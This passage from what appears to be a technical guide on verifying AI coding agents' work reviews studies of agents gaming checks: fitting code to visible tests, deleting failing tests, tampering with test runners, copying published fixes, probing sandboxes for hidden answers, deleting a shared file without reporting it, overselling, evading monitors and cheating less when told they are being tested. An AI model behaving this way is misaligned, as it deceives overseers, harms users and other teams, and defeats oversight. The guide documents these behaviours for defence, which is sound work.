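An acceptance check can use the same method with the null hypothesis that the work fails on at least a fraction *p*<sub>0</sub> of generated inputs. Each clean test multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>), and a failure sets it to zero. For a 5% error rate, the evidence has to reach 20, which takes about 3/*p*<sub>0</sub> clean tests, the same as the earlier bound.

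Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses, shuffling the data to create cases in which the claim was false. With a target false-positive rate of 10%, it validated 8.2% to 10.3% of the false claims and 58% to 64% of the true ones. When they combined the p-values with Fisher's method, an older technique that doesn't account for stopping early, the system validated 17% to 31% of the false claims. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who worked on one of the sets had similar error rates to POPPER but took almost ten times as long.

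The guarantee depends on the agents choosing relevant experiments and calculating valid p-values. Without the relevance check, POPPER validated up to 34% of false claims. The choice of model mattered even more. With the same formula and 10% target, Claude 3.5 Haiku validated 78% of the false claims on one set.

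## Running the acceptance check: who searches, what the agent sees, how failures are handled

The easiest way to arrange a search is to tell the agent that wrote the code to test it well. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu tried this in September 2026 with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had to write a decoder for Zstd, a data compression format. As in an earlier experiment by Luu, it had the format's specification but no access to the internet or the hidden tests. Luu compared 26 prompts. One didn't mention testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as fuzzing, property-based testing or a theorem prover. Luu ran each prompt about 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort, and a run succeeded if the program passed every hidden test.

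No technique did far better than the rest. The prompt that didn't mention testing and "Make no mistakes", which Luu had included as a joke, both did better than most.

Luu found that agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and used the technique named in the prompt superficially. When the prompt asked for differential testing, none of the 160 runs produced two complete implementations to compare. Some agents wrote part of the decoder twice and put the same bug in both copies. When the prompt named QuickCheck, 63 of 160 runs checked a single property. Agents told to fuzz mostly sent the decoder random bytes, which it rejected immediately. Only 10 of those 160 runs generated random inputs with a valid structure, but about half of the 10 found real bugs.

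Writing more tests didn't help either. When agents were told to write tests first, they wrote about twice as many as usual and got worse results. Many tests used inputs too simple to expose a mistake. For example, Zstd splits some data into four streams, and agents tested this with four identical streams, which would hide any mix-up between them. Zstd also reverses the order of some bits. One agent listed this as a risk, then tested it with a sequence that reads the same in both directions.

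Luu got similar results with 40 runs per prompt on IMAP, an email protocol, but warns against reading much into the ranking of techniques. The experiment also tested only brief instructions. In Luu's experience, agents write reasonable tests once a person has set up a structure for testing and triage and corrected their first attempts.

### How much an agent's own checks prove

A passing test may have nothing to do with the bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fix how a function formats dates for different countries. If the agent tests only that the function returns text, the test passes both before and after the repair.

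To find out how common this is, Xu and Wu recorded 643 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fix bugs from 110 tasks. Whenever the agent ran a check after its first edit, they replayed the check on the original buggy code and on the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the buggy code. Such a check can't establish that the bug is gone, though it may show that the patch hasn't broken something else. In 23.8% of the runs without any intervention, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than this.

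Other checks were too strict. Of the 1,377 checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's patch, 26.9% also failed on the developers' fix, so as acceptance tests they would reject correct work.

Agents have improved at reproducing bugs. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents from 2024 often failed to reproduce them at all. In Xu and Wu's study, 72.9% of the runs without an intervention included at least one check that detected the bug, but nothing in the agent's tools distinguished that check from the uninformative ones.

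Xu and Wu then gave the agent automated feedback after each passing check on whether that check also passed on the buggy code. The share of runs with only uninformative evidence fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent received a general reminder to test the reported behaviour. The share of tasks solved hardly changed (66.8% against 66.0%), so the feedback improved the evidence but not the code. In a smaller trial with GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder alone helped, and the feedback added no measurable benefit.

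The replay took a median of 11 seconds per run, which is short enough for an acceptance check for bug fixes to repeat it on every test the agent submits. A test that also passes on the old code should not count as evidence that the bug is gone.

### The case for a separate tester

Seeing faulty code makes a model worse at testing it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected wrong solutions that five models had written for Python tasks and kept those that passed at least half of the reference tests. The models' tests detected 25% of the faults when the models hadn't seen the code and 14% when they had. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

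A separate tester should therefore start in a new conversation. Like Shukla and colleagues' requirements-first tester, it should work from the request before it opens the code. It should preferably be a different model, since copies of the same model share more of their mistakes than different models do.

The project, not the agent, should start the tester. When Luu asked in the prompt for an audit of the finished code, 152 of 160 runs included one, but only 42 used an independent agent. Those 42 runs did worse than the others, though agents may have asked for help mainly when the work was going badly.

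The computing cost can be small. *ADAPT* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests for pull requests. With GPT-5 mini, the agent produced a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new code for 383 of 426 pull requests, for a total of $16.62, or about four cents per pull request. Across all its runs, 85% of the candidate tests didn't meet this condition, and a tool filtered them out. However, a search for counterexamples needs tests that fail on the new code, and each failure takes further work to judge.

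False rejections can be a bigger drawback of the check than the computing it requires. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) had a separate model accept or reject other agents' code. It stopped most shortcuts but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the models they tried accepted more shortcuts when told that the code had passed the default tests, so the tester shouldn't see earlier verdicts.

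A separate tester still needs a good oracle. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests detected at most about 30% of the faults, even when the models had a description of the correct behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults.

### What the agent may see

An agent can repair its work more easily if it sees the input that failed, but it can also fit the work to that input. Suppose the check reports that the bill-splitting function loses a cent when two people split a one-cent bill. The agent could correct the division or add a special case for one-cent bills.

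Even without any fitting, each new attempt gives wrong work another chance to pass. If the check catches each wrong version with probability *d*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* wrong versions gets through is

1 − *d<sup>k</sup>*.

With *d* = 0.7, this is 30% after one attempt, 66% after three and 83% after five. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that understands the failure may fix the fault, while one that only reacts to the check's output may find a way past the check. Hu and colleagues saw the second pattern in several models. These models rarely copied a teammate's shortcut at first, but did so more often after their own code had failed and they had received the test output.

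A project can combine several measures to keep feedback useful:

- Draw fresh random inputs for every attempt. A special case for one-cent bills then gains the agent almost nothing, because most other uneven bills still fail. The check has to record the random seed so that it can reproduce a failure. New seeds don't help if the generator leaves out a whole category of input, such as refunds.
- Show counterexamples only after the agent submits, and only one or a few at a time. An agent that can run the whole check as it works can keep adjusting the code until the check passes. The expected answers also need protection. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, the agent's code runs under a user account that can't read them.
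- Keep a second generator in reserve and use it once, on the version that survives the main search. If it also catches 70% of wrong versions, independently of the first, the 83% chance of a false acceptance after five attempts falls to 25%. Once the agent has seen a counterexample from this generator, the next version needs a different one or a human reviewer.
- Limit the number of attempts, perhaps to three, and then pass the work to a person. CoHarden's results levelled off after its third round, so a limit like this may cost little.

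None of these measures requires hiding the requirements. The agent should be told that refunds are valid input, even if it never learns which refunds the check will use.

### From a failing input to a decision

Suppose the agent has repaired the bill-splitting function so that it drops any fraction of a cent from each share, then charges the leftover cents to the first few people, one each. This works for every bill. The tester then extends the generator to negative amounts, which stand for refunds. When five people share a refund of 4,718 cents, their shares add up to only 4,715. The check handles the failure in seven steps.

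1. Reproduce it. The check runs the same input on the same version in a clean environment. Two runs aren't always enough, because a failure that appears a third of the time stays hidden in both of them four times out of nine.
2. Shrink it. The input becomes a refund of one cent between two people, who both get nothing. The smaller input has to break the same rule as the original one. If it breaks another rule, it is a separate failure.
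3. Confirm that the input is valid. The request mentions only bills, so the tester looks at the code that calls the function. If that code never passes a negative amount, the generator is wrong, and the search continues without sending the work back.
4. Decide whether the code or the requirement is wrong. If refunds are valid and have to add up exactly, one person should get the cent and the code is at fault. But the requester might prefer to give everyone the same refund, in which case the property is wrong. The agent shouldn't make this decision alone, since changing the requirement is an easy way to pass.
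5. Repair the code. The agent receives the input, the wrong output and the broken rule. The check first tries the new version on similar inputs, such as two cents among three people, to reveal a repair that handles only the reported case.
6. Keep the counterexample as a regression test. The test must fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. It should check that the shares add up, not who gets the extra cent, unless the requester cares about that.
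7. Search again from the start.

The tester should also record how each failure ended. If many end at the third step, the generator needs work. If many end with a change to the requirement, the request was unclear, and other agents may be misreading it too.

### Meta's tests for each code change

Meta runs a similar process on code changes its engineers submit. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) sets out the idea. Most test generators produce what the paper calls hardening tests, which pass on the current code and protect it against later changes, so they can't reveal a bug the code already has. A catching test is meant to fail on the new code, and a just-in-time test is one a program writes when the change arrives.

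The program may have several hours to run, because it only needs to finish before a person reviews the change. Harman and colleagues cite a median of 1.75 hours before the first response to a pull request, but that figure includes instant replies from bots, and they consider eight hours more realistic for a human response.

Meta (2026) summarises the process in six steps, and Becker and colleagues describe how each works:

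1. An engineer submits a change. Each night, the system selects the previous day's changes with a high risk of serious failures.
2. A model infers what the change is meant to do from the code, title and summary, then lists ways in which an attempt to do it could go wrong.
3. For each risk, the model writes a mutant of the old code that contains the mistake.
4. The model writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant. The system then runs the test on the new code. A failure there is a possible bug.
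5. Fixed rules and a group of models estimate whether the failure is a real bug or a false alarm.
6. The engineer receives a short question about the change in behaviour.

Alarms were rare. The process generated 811 tests for 617 changes, and 52 of the tests (6.4%) failed on the new code, raising alarms for 7.9% of the changes. A simpler method that treated the whole change as a mutant raised alarms for 4.0% of changes. Tests written without knowledge of the change failed on it only 0.8% to 2.0% of the time. Across all the methods Becker and colleagues compared, 231 of 22,126 tests (1%) passed on the old code and failed on the new.

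Most alarms were false. Some came from a broken test runner or a badly built mock (a stand-in for another part of the system). Others came from tests that failed over details such as the order of entries in a list of settings. An alarm was more promising if a value had changed from true to false even though the engineer hadn't edited the code that defined it. Any change in behaviour was also suspicious if the engineer had only meant to tidy the code.

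The models reduced the number of alarms people had to review by about 70%. At least 98% of the alarms they marked as false were false, but a high rate was to be expected because nearly all the alarms were false to begin with. Becker and colleagues believe the discarded alarms included no real bugs.

Engineers confirmed eight bugs out of 41 questions, a success rate of 19.5%. Reviewers had already picked out the most promising alarms, so the rate for unfiltered alarms would probably be much lower. Two of the eight led to extra safeguards in the code, and engineers abandoned two other changes.

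The team helped engineers dismiss false alarms quickly by describing the change in behaviour and asking whether it was expected, instead of sending a failing test to debug. An engineer can quickly tell whether a value should have changed from true to false. A new order of items deep in a large data structure takes much longer to assess, so that kind of alarm needs stronger evidence before it is sent to an engineer. When an agent wrote the change, the question should go to the person who requested the change, because the agent may have misread the request and think the resulting behaviour is expected.

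### Measuring the check with known answers

To measure its check, a project needs mutants and several correct solutions. For the bill-splitting function, it could use the three earlier mutants (a lost remainder, one person paying everything, too few shares) and a fourth that loses leftover cents only on refunds. The three correct versions differ in whether they give the leftover cents to the first people, the last people or people chosen at random. The table shows how four checks would judge all these versions. All the checks except the fixed tests run on many generated inputs.

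| Check | Wrong versions accepted | Correct versions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed tests: 100 cents among four people and 90 among three | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 3 |
| Exact comparison with a program that gives leftover cents to the first people | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Three properties, on bills only | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 3 |
| Three properties, on bills and refunds | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

A project that measured only false acceptances would rate the exact comparison as highly as the best property check.

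Four mutants are too few to estimate an error rate. By the 3/*n* rule, a check would have to reject all of about 60 mutants to bring the upper bound on its false acceptance rate down to 5%.

If a mutant passes, the tester can write a test to catch it, as SWE-ABS does. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) measured how well a model does this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for four Python modules, and a tool made small changes to each module to see which mutants the tests missed. The same model, acting as critic, then received the surviving mutants and wrote tests aimed at them. Over five repetitions per module, the new tests caught an average of 78% of the survivors, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%.

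A new test counted only if it passed twice on the unchanged module. In an earlier experiment, this kind of screening removed 19 tests that expected the wrong result. The screening works because the unchanged module serves as the known correct version. An acceptance check can't assume that a new submission is correct, so it has to screen tests on other correct solutions.

A critic from another provider, GPT-5.6 Terra, caught about 18 percentage points more of the survivors at less than a fifth of the cost. This was only a pilot comparison, and much of the difference came from a single repetition and some from technical failures.

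In Otterson's experiment, a limit on output length silently cut off the wordier model's replies, so the first analysis found an overwhelming but spurious difference between the two critics. In another case, a project's existing tests caught none of 255 mutants because the tests never imported the mutated module. A project can guard against such errors by running its check on an obvious fault, which it must reject, and on an unchanged correct version, which it must accept.

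After the tester has used a set of mutants to improve the check, the project needs new mutants to measure how good the check is. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them, and a person should remove them from the count. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) cites evidence that mutation scores are a weaker guide to how well tests find bugs already in the code than to how well they protect correct code from later changes. This is another reason to include agents' real mistakes in the measurement.

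### How an accepted shortcut affects other agents

False acceptances can also influence later work, because agents on the same project often read what others have submitted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one incorrect visible test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to fit their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it.

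Of the agents that saw an accepted shortcut in the record, 94% took one themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Exposure may not explain the whole difference, because teammates had produced these records, and some problems may have been more prone to shortcuts than others. When Vaid controlled what the record contained, one accepted shortcut raised the shortcut rate from 44% to 96% for the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

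Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted shortcut. But Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that one company's models are generally safer.

The description of the check made agents more likely to take a shortcut, even when no one had taken one before. After reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents took a shortcut, compared with 4 of 68 that hadn't read this.

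Rejecting a shortcut only partly deterred later agents from taking one. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 shortcuts, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a shortcut in the record still took one. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents took a shortcut when the earlier one had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

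All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first shortcut in most of the experiments, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary projects. The effect also didn't always carry over to new work. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% took a shortcut on the next problem if the predecessor had seen a shortcut accepted, compared with 32% if it hadn't.

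Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. If a shortcut gets through anyway, the project should correct the record. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the shortcut from the record would work better.

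## Shortcuts that survive the search

An adversarial search can end without a counterexample even though the agent took a shortcut. Sometimes the generator never produces an input that would expose the shortcut. Sometimes it does, but the oracle accepts the wrong result. Sometimes the result is correct, and the only problem is how the agent obtained it. More tests may help in the first case but not in the other two.

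Some of these faults are accidental. An agent that forgets a rare case can submit the same code as one that hides a fault there, and the check has to catch the fault either way.

### Stored answers and special cases

Suppose the bill-splitting function stores the right shares for every bill in the project's tests but loses the remainder on all others. Changing a tested bill by one cent is enough to expose the shortcut.

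Small changes are less effective when the special case is broad. A special case that covers 90% of the generator's inputs passes 100 independent tests about three times in 100,000, but one that covers 99% passes them 37% of the time. If the generator never draws a bill above $100, a function that is correct for bills up to $100 and wrong for larger ones will always pass, so the generator should cover the whole range that the requirements allow.

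In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of detecting such code. They gave agents programming-contest problems in an environment where it was easy to store the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model acting as judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and held-out tests added little, possibly because programs written without cheating fail them too. An acceptance check can reject a program that fails held-out tests whether or not the agent cheated. It still benefits from a judge that reads the code, because a long table of answers is easy to see even when the table covers every test.

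### Symptoms that disappear while the fault remains

An image reader crashes on some valid files, and an agent repairs it by catching the error and returning a blank image. Like many repairs in the fuzzing benchmarks, this one only stops the crash. To expose it, the oracle has to compare the image with another reader's output for the same file.

Yao and colleagues found a stranger case with TestJack. The task involved saving compressed snapshots of a program's state, and a test checked that one snapshot was smaller than another. Code written by Gemini 3.1 Pro cut off the end of the compressed data whenever it was too long. The shortened data passed the size test but was no longer a valid compressed file. A round-trip property would have exposed the damage.

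An agent can also get rid of a failure by deleting the test that exposes it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to convert a project's integration tests to a new setting. It deleted one that kept failing, then reported that it had converted the tests. If a task doesn't involve the tests, the check can run its own copy, which the agent can't change. Here the agent had to edit the tests, so the check would need to compare the lists of tests before and after and require an explanation for any that were missing.

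### Faults behind a rare condition

Imagine a function that takes a 64-bit account number and gives a wrong answer for exactly one of them. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible numbers, so at a billion random tests a second, finding the faulty one would take an average of

2<sup>64</sup> / 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds ≈ 585 years.

Trying every number in order would halve the average. A thousand machines drawing at random would still need about seven months.

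An accidental fault may hardly matter, because ordinary use will almost never trigger it. But someone who planted the fault knows the number that triggers it and can enter that number at any time. The 3/*n* bound on the failure rate assumes that future inputs resemble the generator's, so it doesn't apply when that person chooses the inputs.

A guided search sometimes does much better. If the code compares bytes one at a time, a coverage-guided fuzzer needs about 16,000 tries to match eight of them, by the earlier estimate of 256*n*<sup>2</sup>. If it doesn't, a dictionary can supply the value. Both methods fail if the code computes the condition in a way that hides which input satisfies it.

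Reading the code may then be the only practical way to notice the problem. Test coverage can show the reader where to look. TestJack, for example, lists the branches of a patch that the benchmark's own tests never execute and checks whether the request calls for what those branches do. The reader should question a branch that handles a single account number, even if nobody can trigger it. An acceptance check can send the work back until the agent removes such a branch or identifies the requirement behind it.

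Some rare faults have no separate branch in the code, so tests can execute every part of it without triggering them. For example, (*a* + *b*)/2 gives the midpoint of two positions, but with signed 32-bit integers the sum overflows once it exceeds 2,147,483,647. A test generator that includes values near the limits of the number type will find this fault quickly.

Black-box search, which runs the work without looking inside it, also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can backdoor a machine-learning model so that no efficient search using only queries can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ.

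### Harm the oracle doesn't cover

A sign-up page can store passwords as plain text and still let users register and log in, with no input producing a wrong answer. If someone later steals the database, they can read every password.

Once somebody has thought of a particular harm, the check can often test for it. For example, it could register users with random passwords and search the stored data for those passwords. Finding one would be a counterexample. But this depends on choosing the right oracle, and nobody can list every poor security decision in advance, so code that handles passwords, payments or permissions also needs a security reviewer.

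Agents can also do harm while they work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores compiled code for reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Its work would have passed a check that measured only free space.

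Limiting what the agent can delete is more reliable than looking for damage afterwards. The check should also compare the system before and after the task, including parts the agent had no reason to touch.

### Correct work from a forbidden source

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in an open-source library, finds the published fix and copies it. The code works, so no counterexample exists. Only the record of the agent's work, such as its commands, network requests and opened files, can show where the fix came from.

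Copying a published fix isn't always wrong. A maintainer who just wants the bug gone may be glad of one, if the licence allows it. Copying matters more when someone uses the result to judge the agent. A long run of correct patches is a reason to trust the next one, but a much weaker reason if the agent copied them and the next bug has no published fix.

Copying and similar shortcuts can account for a large share of successes. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 security exercises. Under the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the system that ran the test. Excluding those passes, the rate was 26.1%.

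Telling the models not to cheat helped, though not reliably. The harshest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the prompt increased cheating in four models. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated can't replace checking the record. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

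Even with a complete record, people have to decide what counts as cheating. For example, a model may have seen the published fix during training. The language-model judge in *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) treats a deliberate attempt to recall the original project's code as cheating and checks the agent's reasoning for it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts recall as honest because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. A project should decide what counts as cheating before it starts rejecting work, and tell the agent which sources it may use.

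### Monitoring how agents work

*The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's June 2026 study, measured how often seven suspicious behaviours occurred and whether they correlated with passing. An automated reviewer examined the records of a Qwen-Turbo model working on its training tasks. The team had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and cut off network access wherever a task didn't need it. The model passed 60.0% of all runs.

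| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
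| Retrieving a stored copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the two behaviours that could obtain a finished answer were more common among runs that passed, and all the correlations were weak (−0.113 to 0.054). The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its precautions had made the other shortcuts less rewarding. That is plausible, but agents may also turn to shortcuts when a task is going badly, and those runs would have passed less often anyway.

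The team then built a monitor that read the full record of each run. During further training, the monitor reduced the model's reward whenever the record matched a known shortcut, such as opening the original pull request. Periodically, another agent reviewed recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the list of known shortcuts.

The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The average share of runs that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

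The total pass rate, which is the sum of these figures, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more.

According to the paper's introduction, the improvement came from the monitor together with a task-quality judge, a model that filters out tasks with unclear instructions or tests that don't match them. The detailed comparison is only between results with and without the monitor, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

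A larger reason for caution about the 0.56% is that the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a shortcut it couldn't recognise would count as clean work. A model trained this way might learn to avoid the listed patterns while still taking other shortcuts. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but a separate audit by people or a different model would be a better test.

An acceptance check can use a monitor without training anything. If the monitor flags a submission, the check can hold it until someone has read the relevant part of the record. Rejecting it automatically would be harsh, because many suspicious actions have innocent explanations.

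### Looking for answers that aren't there

The shortcuts in the Qwen study could sometimes succeed. Gui wanted to know whether agents given problems from outside the public benchmarks would still look for the answers in an environment that didn't contain them.

Gui built 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, choosing ones that models solved on some attempts and failed on others. The agents had no network access and could read files but not change them. Gui also removed every later commit from the projects' histories. Claude Opus 4.8 and eight models from Chinese developers each attempted every task three times.

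Nearly every model tried to recover the answer. Most runs began with honest work, and the attempts started when that stalled. Gui sorts them into three levels of severity:

- Low: looking through the project's history for commits made after the version the agent received.
- High: searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted commits that might contain the fix.
- Critical: scanning the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs).

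Attempts were rare on easy problems, and more models tended to make them on harder ones. Some models identified the task as part of a benchmark and kept searching.

None of this helped the agents, so checking the finished patch would not have revealed it. It would still matter to a project with a less restricted environment. On a programmer's own computer, the same disk scan could reach passwords and other people's code.

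Gui's classification depends on judging what an agent was looking for. The critical level includes listing installed packages and system libraries, which an honest programmer might do to find out what is available. The low level is also close to ordinary work, so Gui excludes routine browsing of the full history.

Gui argues that the models learned this habit during training, in environments that leaked the answer. The models used similar sequences of commands, which fits that explanation. But Gui didn't test it by training models with and without such leaks, so the cause remains uncertain.

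### Auditing results that have already passed

An auditor who has a correct solution can look for shortcuts in work that has already passed. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues did this with TestJack, whose tests had to follow from the request and pass on the known fix. After the audit, the overall success rate of the agents they studied fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

The results varied greatly between benchmarks.

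| Benchmark | Passing results audited | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The two highest rates come from benchmarks with new tests written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of tests inherited from pull requests. The SWE-Marathon figure is based on only two tasks, but DeepSWE has 113. Developers can't assume that their tests are strong just because they were written carefully.

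TestJack searches directly for several kinds of shortcut: stored answers, special treatment of tested inputs, code that detects the test environment, changes to the test system, and functions that only pretend to do the work. It also runs the official tests on the unmodified project to find those that pass without a patch. It must back any suspicion with a test that fails on the submission, so a copied fix that works would pass the audit.

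Many of the refuted results were probably oversights. Some requests also leave an important requirement unstated. If most of the passing results from more than half the models miss that requirement, TestJack attributes the failure to the request and doesn't refute the work. This rule protects agents from unfair tests, but it can also excuse a mistake that most models share, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

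Tests aimed at individual submissions refuted far more results than tests written in advance. On three of the benchmarks, SWE-ABS, which strengthens the tests before examining any submission, refuted only 9.9% of the results that TestJack's full audit refuted. The comparison somewhat favours TestJack, because its own audit is the standard.

The cheaper version of TestJack, which reuses tests across submissions, refuted 1,863 results on those three benchmarks, but only 49.2% of these refutations matched the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague requests. A project could use this version to choose work for closer review, but not to reject work automatically.

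### How often agents cheat now

Most of these studies gave agents difficult tasks or tempting opportunities, so their rates don't show what happens in everyday use. Zhang examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce in August 2026. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest came from Transluce's own work.

A language model judged whether each session showed overselling or monitor evasion. Overselling includes calling unfinished work complete or hiding remaining errors. Monitor evasion means that an agent weakens the review of its work without permission. A case counted as severe if it was both blatant and persistent, or if it had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to users.

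In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Different models, tasks or users could explain the gap, so neither pair of figures reliably estimates the rates at another organisation. The figures also exclude milder cases and other shortcuts, such as stored answers.

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from Gray Swan, which measured how often 20 models cheated during ordinary tasks. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

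OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 come directly from Gray Swan's tracker, and the others come from a Ukrainian-language news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
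| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model can therefore greatly affect how many shortcuts reach the acceptance check, but the rates for a single model also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different, still unfinished benchmark.

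A model may also behave better when it knows that someone is testing it. On one task designed to tempt it, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They are still a reason to measure cheating on a project's own work, using tasks that don't look like tests.

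According to the same post, peralice first thought that the grader had flagged honest solutions by mistake, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of them sounded reasonable. But the code used slightly different numbers from those in the descriptions, and the difference mattered. A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary could easily miss such a difference.

### Giving agents an honest way to report a problem

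Agents often take shortcuts because the check itself is faulty and no honest solution can pass. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether agents would report the fault if they had an easy way to do so.

Eight models worked on nine programming problems with defective tests, some of which rejected valid answers. In the basic version, the models stored answers or edited the test files in 23.6% of runs. On nine similar problems with sound tests, the rate was close to zero.

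Gomez then tried several remedies. A sentence in the prompt forbidding such shortcuts lowered the rate to 16.9%, a tool for reporting faulty tests lowered it to 15.0%, and a written policy that named the forbidden shortcuts lowered it to 9.7%. The policy and the reporting tool together lowered it to 5.3%, and six of the eight models stopped cheating. The agents solved about as many problems as before, so they weren't using reports to avoid difficult work.

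Of the reports agents filed with the tool, 99.4% identified a real defect, compared with 85.8% of the concerns that monitoring picked up. These figures come from only nine faulty problems, so the exact rates may not carry over to other projects. Still, a reporting tool takes little effort to add, and it could prevent some of the copying that begins when other agents see a shortcut that a check has accepted.

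A report should pause the check until someone has looked at the suspected fault. If the project treats every report as a failed submission, the agent again has to choose between failing honestly and cheating. The project still has to protect its tests, because 15 of the 19 remaining cases in Gomez's experiment involved changes to the test files.
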